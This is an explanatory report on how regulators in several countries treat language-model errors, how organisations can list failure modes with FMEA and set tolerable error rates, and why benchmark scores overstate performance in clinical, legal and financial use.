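Other supervisors define a model more broadly. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles (SS1/23) have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can include a system that produces text. The authority expects banks to identify and classify their models, govern them, develop them soundly, validate them independently and limit the damage when they perform badly.

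Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, and review and monitor each one in proportion to its rating.

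The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025 by proposing guidelines specifically for AI. They would cover generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions, with controls over the whole life of a system, including testing, human oversight and monitoring. Institutions would have twelve months to adapt once the guidelines were final, and the final wording may differ.

A bank that operates in Toronto and New York may therefore need to put the same language model through formal review in one city but not the other. The simplest course is to prepare the evidence once, to the stricter standard. None of the three supervisors sets a maximum error rate for language models, so the bank would still have to choose its own.

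### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its strictest testing duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding who may receive public benefits and prioritising emergency patients. They also include products such as medical devices that already need an independent assessment before sale. The hypothetical hospital group's discharge tool would be high-risk if it counted as such a device. If it were only documentation software, these duties would probably not apply.

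Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults within the system and in its surroundings. The provider must state the accuracy level and its metric in the instructions for use. This figure may not be the one buyers need, because systems with the same accuracy can carry very different risks. The benefits agency's two letter-drafting systems, for example, both get 99% of facts right, but one is far more dangerous than the other.

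Deployers must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess its effects on people's rights before first use.

The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied these rules to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed a delay, with final dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Omnibus has since moved enforcement for the Annex III uses to late 2027.

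Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed a 2025 deadline and then aimed to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law, so the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means. Until the Commission recognises them, providers have to interpret "appropriate" themselves and keep evidence to support their interpretation.

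### What public buyers can demand

A government can also set requirements as a customer. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets out what federal agencies must do before they use "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, data quality and possible harm. After launch, it must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

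When a vendor keeps its model secret and an agency cannot examine the code or data, the memorandum says the agency must test the system by other means, such as sending it queries and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. Querying the system directly is safer, because a vendor that holds the test data could tune its product to them. A benefits agency could run old case files through a letter-drafting system and count the serious errors without knowing anything about the underlying model.

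A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, tells agencies to write contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate a system's performance and that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Federal AI policy has changed since, most recently with the autumn executive order, so buyers should check both memoranda for amendments.

Defence has older rules for systems whose failures can kill. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, covers autonomy in weapons, whatever technology provides it. It requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and testing under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Developers must make the systems robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements, but the directive sets no maximum for that probability.

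### Whether a regulator should name an error rate

Bank supervisors have set a tolerable error rate for models of trading losses since the 1990s. Under the Basel standards, an international agreement on bank capital, a bank estimates each day a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors count the days on which it loses more. In a year of 250 trading days, a sound model should produce two or three such days. If there are five or more, the bank has to hold more capital, and at ten the supervisors presume that the model is faulty. The rule makes some allowance for chance, since a sound model would reach five by bad luck in about 11% of years, but ten in only about 0.03%.

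The US Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires voting systems to meet a federal standard, which sets a target of at most one error in ten million ballot positions and a maximum of one in 500,000 during testing. Only errors by the voting system count, not voters' mistakes.

In both cases everyone can agree on what a failure is, whether it is a loss that exceeds the estimate or a mark on the ballot that the machine misses. But two doctors may disagree about whether a discharge summary has left out something important.

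The argument for regulators setting a maximum error rate is that suppliers otherwise choose their own pass marks. One supplier may declare 98% accuracy while another declares 99.5% but doesn't count omissions as errors. A regulator that sets a rate also has to define what counts as an error and how to test for it, which could let buyers compare products. A set rate would also help small hospitals and banks that have no statisticians to work out a tolerable rate.

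Opponents of a general limit on error rates can point out that the tolerable rate depends on the use, and that a single rate can hide severe errors among mild ones. Suppliers may also stop improving their systems once they meet the limit, and a limit that is too strict could keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people now doing the work.

These objections are strong against one rate for all language models but weaker against separate rates for narrow tasks, such as copying a patient's medicines list, where experts can agree on what counts as an error and how severe it is. Regulators could start by setting the definitions and tests while buyers choose the rates. The AI Act does roughly the reverse, since it makes providers commit to thresholds without yet giving them a common way to measure.

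| Regime | Legal force | Required or suggested evidence | Numerical limit on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper, US | None | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation | None; manufacturers would set pass marks before testing |
| SR 26-2, US banks (Federal Reserve) | Not binding; excludes generative and agentic AI | Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring | None; the bank sets thresholds |
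| Examiner framework, US national banks (OCC) | Not binding | Stated purpose, testing, monitoring of average results and rare harm | None |
| SS1/23, UK banks | Supervisory expectations | Classification and independent validation of models | None |
| Guideline E-23, Canada | Supervisory guideline from 1 May 2027 | Inventory, risk ratings, review, monitoring | None |
| AI guidelines, Singapore | Proposed in November 2025 | Testing and controls throughout the system's life | None |
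| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law; listed uses from late 2027 | Risk management, tests against preset thresholds, declared accuracy | None; the provider sets thresholds |
| M-25-21, US federal agencies | Binding on agencies | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring | None |
| Directive 3000.09, US defence | Binding within the department | Verification and realistic testing | None |
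| Basel rules on trading-loss models | Binding once a country adopts them | Daily comparison of estimated and actual losses | Ten excess losses in 250 days |
| US federal voting-system standard | Binding by statute | Accuracy tests of the equipment | One error in 500,000 ballot positions in testing |

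## Listing the ways the system can fail and setting tolerable rates

Since none of these regimes limits a language model's errors, each organisation has to set its own tolerances. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the intended use and its limits.
2. Trace each point at which an output affects a person or a payment.
3. List the failure modes at each point.
4. Grade the severity of each failure mode.
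5. Set a tolerance for each grade.
6. Assign each failure mode a test.

### Fixing the use and tracing its effects

A statement of use should be specific enough that a tester can tell whether a case falls inside it. The hypothetical hospital group might write that the tool drafts discharge summaries from the patient's record for a clinician to correct and sign, and that it does not recommend treatment or send anything. If a ward later wanted the tool to write advice leaflets for patients, the group would have to treat that as a new use and start a new list of possible failures.

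The team then traces the effects of a summary from the record to the patient. After the clinician signs it, the family doctor may change a prescription because of it, and the patient takes the medicine. In a bank, the final effect might be a refused loan or a payment to the wrong account.

Some failures happen before the model writes anything. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool built into the record system of a Dutch academic hospital. The tool gave the model the clinical notes but no separate laboratory results or vital signs, so the model received those only if a note mentioned them. If no note mentioned a dangerous potassium level, even a perfect model would leave it out. In six of 300 cases the tool produced no summary. The study excluded these from its comparison of quality, but a hospital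 would have to count them as failures.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have a standard method for the listing step, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and hospitals already use it. Of the 62 studies in a *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 used FMEA. A team draws a map of the process, lists what could go wrong at each step and works out the effects. It then scores each failure mode for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D), usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

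RPN = S × O × D

A high detectability score means people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The team chooses a cut-off and acts on every failure mode above it.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, hospital staff from several professions examined how tissue samples travel from the operating theatre to the pathologist, starting with the request and ending when the laboratory receives the sample. They scored each possible failure by criteria they had agreed locally. The method needs no special software. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* did its calculations in a spreadsheet so that people without technical training could audit them.

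Multiplying the scores can hide the worst failures. Suppose the hospital group scores a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detectability, for an RPN of 80. A clumsy sentence that the family doctor has to read twice scores 2, 9 and 5, for an RPN of 90. With a cut-off of 85, the group would work on the sentence and ignore the overdose. *fNIRS in global child health research*, which applied FMEA to a brain-imaging project in Bangladesh, therefore reviewed the most severe problems separately, whatever their combined score. The group should do the same and use the RPN only to decide what to examine first, especially since the occurrence score is a guess before testing.

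The team making the list should include people who receive the output, such as a family doctor and a pharmacist, because they know which mistakes they would act on. A general list can prompt them, such as the one in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), which describes fifteen failure modes, including wrong use of tools, changes in behaviour between versions and "context-boundary degradation". The team has to translate such terms into events that a clinician could recognise. For example, "context-boundary degradation" might become "after a six-month stay, the draft ignores the first month's notes".

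### Errors in clinical summaries

A team can use published studies to find failure modes it has overlooked and to estimate roughly how common they are. Omissions are usually the most frequent failure in clinical summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* covers 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI-written chart summaries. The physicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations, according to Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*. One hallucination was dangerous because the summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

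Lin and colleagues also had two clinicians look for omissions in 25 accounts of hospital stays written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per account. That figure counts an omission if either clinician confirmed it, so requiring both to agree would have given a lower one. But they judged only ten candidates per account, all picked out by software, so the accounts may contain other omissions.

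Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in notes written by GPT-4. The notes left out 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts. The team graded 44% of the hallucinations as major rather than minor, against 16.7% of the omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. But omissions were much more common, so there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that tested only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

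The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. Those hallucinations affected 191 sentences in 450 notes, which can be reported as 1.47% of sentences or as 42 affected sentences per 100 notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different units may account for part of that range. The hospital group needs a rate per summary because its exposure is measured in summaries.

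A system with a good average score can also make more dangerous errors. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared ward round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning. Three senior emergency physicians marked the records without knowing who or what had written them.

| Result | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
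| Mean quality score, out of 25 | 23.30 | 24.14 | 23.86 |
| Errors per record | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Omissions per record | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Invented facts per record | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Records with potential for permanent harm or worse | 5 (2.0%) | 8 (3.1%) | 2 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek's model had the highest quality score and the most records that could have caused permanent harm. Zhu and colleagues report the difference in harmful records as statistically significant, but a standard chi-square test on these counts gives about a one in six chance of differences at least this large if the true rates were equal. The evidence for a difference in omissions is much stronger.

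In the Dutch study, which is the closest to the hospital group's plan, Mehri and colleagues compared 292 summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o with the physicians' own. The median total scores were identical, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. Twenty of the model's summaries (6.8%) were seriously incomplete, and five of those lacked medication details. The reviewers noticed no hallucinations, but they did not have the full record, so they could not have recognised a plausible one.

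Newer models have replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and may have lower error rates. A hospital should therefore use these studies to list the kinds of error, but measure the rates itself.

### Errors in law, finance and public services

Lawyers need reliable citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) put about 200 questions to legal research tools that search a database of real cases before answering. It counted an answer as hallucinated if the answer misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claims. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Some questions contained a deliberate false premise, so the rates in ordinary work may have been lower. The vendors have changed these products since the 2024 tests.

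A law firm should list invented cases and misused real ones as separate failure modes. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to discover that it does not support the argument.

In finance, many errors are numerical. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard et al., 2025) has 537 expert-written questions that require research in US companies' filings. The best model tested, OpenAI's since-superseded o3, answered 46.8% correctly. A bank would also need to know how many of the other answers were confidently stated wrong figures, because staff are more likely to act on those than on an admission that the model could not find the number.

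A model can give bad advice by accepting a false premise in the customer's question. In 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked several AI tools how to invest an annual ISA (tax-free savings) allowance of £25,000. The real allowance was £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed out the mistake. A customer who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. A bank would miss this failure if none of its test questions contained false premises.

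Public agencies face a less visible failure when they use language models to build other prediction tools. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic by having them write such tools for child welfare, healthcare and employment. A child welfare office wants to know which children would come to harm if it did nothing, but its records include children who stayed safe because the office stepped in. A tool that learns from all the records can therefore rate similar children as low-risk, and they may go without help.

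Without guidance, none of the six older models handled this problem in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer ones did so in 23% of their child welfare responses and 2% of their healthcare responses. In 57% of the child welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not solve it in the code, so an official who read only the explanation could have been falsely reassured. The newer models almost always wrote suitable code once the instructions explained how the tool would be used. An agency could require instructions to include this information and have a statistician check what the code estimates.

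### Grading severity

Asgari and colleagues also used a five-grade scale, based on methods for medical devices. The grade depends on both the injury and the number of people affected, so one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". The number matters for software because a tool that always misreads the unit for a medicine may harm everyone who takes it, whereas a doctor who misreads it once harms one patient.

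The hospital group uses three grades. An error is severe if it could cause serious injury or death, such as a wrong dose of an anticoagulant (a blood thinner). It is moderate if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment without risking serious injury, and minor otherwise. Each failure mode gets the grade of the worst error it could plausibly produce. Testers still grade each error individually, because omitting a follow-up appointment, for example, can be anything from harmless to grave depending on the patient. Two clinicians should grade each error independently and a senior colleague should settle disagreements, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues.

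### Ways to set a tolerance

Many organisations will require the system to be at least as good as the people who do the work now. This standard is easy to explain, and it compares the system with the real alternative. The hospital can measure the human error rate by marking past summaries under the same rules. The comparison has to cover each failure mode, since people and models make different mistakes. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians invented slightly more than the model but left out less. The human rate may also be too high to accept. If the physicians' 0.8% rate in the poisoning study applied to 100,000 discharge summaries, about 780 a year could cause permanent harm.

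Safety engineers set a maximum rate for each class of severity. In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy the aircraft may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in ten million hours for a hazardous failure and once in 100,000 for a major one. Regulators derived the strictest limit from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left one in a billion for each.

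This approach prevents good results on minor errors from offsetting bad results on severe ones, and it requires the organisation to divide a total tolerable failure rate among the failure modes. The aviation numbers do not apply to language models. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of an aircraft system from the known rates of its parts, but nobody can do that for a language model, and no hospital could test enough summaries to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

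A tolerance can also be too strict, because refusing a useful system does harm too. Suppose a tool would let a benefits agency pay 20,000 claimants each year a month sooner but would wrongly stop payments to 40 others. Rejecting the tool would protect those 40 but leave the 20,000 waiting an extra month. Weighing the benefits forgone takes this harm into account, but the estimate of benefits often comes from the supplier, and the people who gain are not the people who are harmed. The agency might accept the tool only if it could restore a stopped payment within days.

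These methods work best together. Severity classes structure the tolerances, human failure rates show whether those tolerances are realistic, and estimates of the benefits forgone show what would be lost under a stricter limit.

### The hospital group's tolerance

The hospital group decides that at most ten severe errors a year may reach a patient. With 100,000 summaries a year, the highest tolerable rate is

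10 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 10,000 summaries.

The group counts an error as reaching a patient if it is still in the summary after the clinician has signed it, even if the family doctor notices it and nobody is hurt. The limit of ten covers all severe failure modes together, so wrong doses alone must stay below ten. For moderate and minor errors, the group requires a rate no higher than in the summaries its clinicians write today.

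The choice of ten is a judgement, and the group should record its reasons. It should also count the severe errors in a large sample of its current summaries. If its doctors make more than one severe error per 10,000 summaries, the group could accept a higher rate from the tool for a limited period, provided that the tool makes fewer errors than the doctors and the group is open about accepting the higher rate.

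Some existing likelihood scales are also too coarse for this tolerance. The lowest band that Asgari and colleagues used, "very low", covers anything under 1%. In the hospital group, a rate within that band could mean almost 1,000 severe errors a year.

### Matching each failure mode to a test

The group can now give each failure mode a test that would reveal it:

| Failure mode | Worst plausible grade | Test |
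|---|---|---|
| Wrong anticoagulant dose | Severe | A pharmacist compares every dose in the draft with the prescription record |
| Missing allergy | Severe | Testers add known allergies to test records and count the drafts that omit them |
| Another patient's medicines | Severe | Testers put a misfiled note in the record and see whether the draft uses it |
| Plan reversed, such as "continue" for "stop" | Severe | Two clinicians compare the plan with the notes |
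| Missing follow-up test | Severe | Clinicians list what the summary must contain before they see the draft |
| Clumsy or repetitive wording | Minor | Family doctors rate a sample |
| No draft produced | Minor | The software logs every failed request |

Omissions need particular care because a reviewer who reads only the draft sees nothing to remind them of what is missing. An LLM judge may not help much either, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an "omission blindness" in such judges. As a partial remedy, Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would include in the summary. An LLM judge then checks whether the draft covers the 100 most important ones, for 3 to 13 US cents per summary. Because the model learned from clinicians' choices, it may overlook facts that clinicians habitually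 leave out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a general method for putting such tests together, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (7 August 2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For the hospital group, an Event might be a session in which pharmacists check 500 drafts, the Tool might be their marking form, and the Block might be the accuracy of medication details.

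The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists as follows:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The organisation states what it needs to find out. The hospital group would bring its intended use, failure modes and tolerances to this stage.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and designs the tests, as in the table above.
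3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the results.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the decision, including what the tests left uncertain.

The draft contains no list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, considers this flexibility a strength, because organisations tend to turn fixed lists into box-ticking. But it also means that a small hospital has to design everything itself and may be unable to compare its results with another hospital's. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October, and NIST may still change it.

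NIST also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being good once people aim for it. If the supplier learned that the hospital group tests for missing allergies, it could tune the tool to report allergies without fixing other omissions. The group should therefore withhold its test records from the supplier and change the planted facts in each round.

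## Why a benchmark score may not hold in the workplace

Suppliers can usually show benchmark scores before a buyer has tested anything. A buyer who relies on these scores assumes that the system will do about as well at work as it did on the test. That assumption failed in a randomised trial of chatbots that advise the public on their health. The models named a relevant illness in 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models named one in only about 34%.

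### A trial of medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, who each received one or two of ten invented medical scenarios. The underlying illnesses ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind.

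The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 answers.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. People using the models did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant medical condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. For example, if a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

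The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. The 34% is therefore a poor estimate for a current chatbot. The more lasting result is that the usual tests did not predict which scenarios would go badly. The researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

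A cheaper way to test conversations is to have a second language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their scores on the ten scenarios were also unrelated to real people's scores, so the simulation could not show which illnesses would give real people trouble.

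### Where the 61 points went

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to divide the drop into steps. Each step makes the test more like real use in one respect:

| What the score measures | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a complete case written by doctors | 95% | |
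| The model's answer to a single message written by a patient | 83% | 12 points |
| The model's suggestions over a whole conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient's own conclusion afterwards | 34% | 30 points |

The transcripts help explain these losses. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out necessary information. Only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described almost the same symptoms of a brain bleed, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Users also had trouble picking out the right suggestion. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the users finally listed.

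Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions are about the conversations themselves, such as who writes the messages and how many there are. Testers can check them by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether the patient acts on the advice. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of a patient who ignores a model's correct diagnosis of appendicitis and is no better off than with a wrong one.

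A benchmark built from patients' own messages and long conversations could remove the errors that come from task assumptions, and its score would be closer to 64% than to 95%. But even perfectly realistic conversations would not include the decision the patient makes after closing the chat, so researchers have to observe people to measure it.

The team writes the whole gap as a sum:

deployment score − benchmark score = sum of the changes due to each assumption

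This split is approximate, because the drop attributed to each change depends on the order in which the tester makes the changes. Suppose the tester introduced conversation first, while doctors still wrote the messages. Conversation might do little damage when the messages are clear, so the score might fall only from 95% to 90%. Switching to patients' messages would then lower it to 64%. Conversation would account for 5 points of the 31-point drop instead of 19, and the patients' wording for 26 instead of 12.

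Raman and colleagues conclude that task and outcome assumptions each cause about half of the gap, but this too depends on measuring the human step last. In the table, people kept about 53% of the correct answers (34 ÷ 64). If they had kept the same share when the model was right 95% of the time, the score would have dropped to about 50%, and the human step would account for about 45 of the 61 points. The decomposition also uses 64% for the models' performance, slightly below the trial's own figures, in which the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations. The team offers the split as an illustration from one trial and warns that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

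Suppliers sometimes argue, for similar reasons, that a test was unfair to their product. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI said a critical study of its ChatGPT Health chatbot did not reflect typical use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions that add context. That may be true of a particular product, but conversation lowered the score in the decomposition, so a supplier who makes this argument should be able to show results from real conversations.

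### When users like the advice

Some evaluations ask users whether a system helped them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared such opinions with better evidence at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. In each of 660 visits, a community health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently. In 491 of the visits, the physician also rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Patients with relevant symptoms could have laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, which showed who needed treatment.

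The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary medicine but contained more tests of little use. Weak evidence also suggested that the share of plans with the most severe expected harm fell by about one percentage point. A buyer worried about tail risk would want a larger study of that result.

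The laboratory results show why approval was a poor guide. After reading the advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that were negative and one that was positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one of each was positive. The researchers' screening found anaemia in about 11% of patients, so the model's advice did not direct the extra anaemia tests to the right people. The advice did not significantly improve patients' chances of getting the right treatment for any of the three conditions.

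Three senior academic physicians who read only the notes from 59 of the visits judged the model's advice more favourably. On their ratings, the share of plans with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points after the advice. On the ratings of the physicians who had met the same patients, it fell by 3.6 points, which is again compatible with chance. The two groups disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell whether the academics better understood the long-term risks or the treating physicians had good reason to doubt that these patients would benefit.

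The health workers' plans did not determine anyone's treatment, so the workers may have taken less care than usual, or more because researchers were watching. Even so, a hospital should not accept a survey showing that clinicians are satisfied as evidence of a low error rate.

### Studies in which the model helped

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence that access to a model improves clinicians' diagnoses "limited and mixed", though some of it is clearly favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Some of the clinicians had a decision-support tool based on a language model. Physicians who evaluated the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history than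 those without it, 10% fewer in ordering investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

The clinics avoided one treatment error for every 13.9 visits with the tool. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies that treatment errors fell from about 55% of visits to about 48%. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so the way an organisation introduces a system can change its results. The evidence on patients' health was weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. The 13% reduction in treatment errors was based on physicians' ratings of the visits, while ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction.

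The Kenyan and Nigerian results conflict less than they seem to. Abaluck and colleagues note that the Kenyan study judged quality from records, and the Nigerian doctors who worked from records also saw an improvement. Doctors who see only the records cannot know about a symptom that the clinician failed to notice or write down.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later trial in 16 Kenyan facilities that measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The trial found no sign that the model caused harm, but any benefit was probably modest.

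Medical students gained much more from a chatbot than the British public did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% of the time for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model diagnosed it correctly and none of the others did.

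Students may have gained where the public did not because they know which findings matter and can judge whether a suggestion fits them. Experts can still be misled, though. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians assessing skin conditions were more accurate with a model's help but also relied on it when it was wrong. A hospital should therefore look for tests whose users resemble its own staff or patients, and should count how often users accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

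### Tests that give the wrong impression

A benchmark score can also mislead because of the test itself. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, reviewed 283 benchmarks and identified inflated scores from data contamination as one of three major problems. Contamination means that test items were in the model's training data, so the model can reproduce answers it has already seen. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and gets a share *p* of new items right, then

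score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

A model that has memorised 30% of a test and gets 80% of new items right will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. A buyer relying on that score would expect 14 errors in 100 new cases but get 20.

Tests also stop being useful when most models do very well on them, which researchers call saturation. GLUE, a set of nine English language tasks, was released in 2018. Within about a year, models that built on an earlier one called BERT exceeded the human score, and researchers introduced a harder test, SuperGLUE (Ni et al.). On a saturated test, the gap between 98% and 99% may reflect chance or mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a system that answers everything correctly will score only 98%.

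A test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what its name promises. GLUE was supposed to test language understanding, but its own diagnostic questions showed that models often relied on superficial cues such as shared words. In medicine, exam questions mainly test knowledge, while many errors at work have other causes. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) identified 178 failures among 148 patients. Failures to reason about the patient's circumstances, which a knowledge test would do little to predict, outnumbered factual errors six to one.

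Agreement with clinical guidelines can mislead in the same way. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics in which a model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet the model made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians at least partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of the total. Follow-up found that this had harmed no patients. Few published evaluations would reveal such problems. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* reports that only 5% of the evaluations, which Bedi and colleagues reviewed and which date from 2022 to 2024, used real patient data. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with exam questions.

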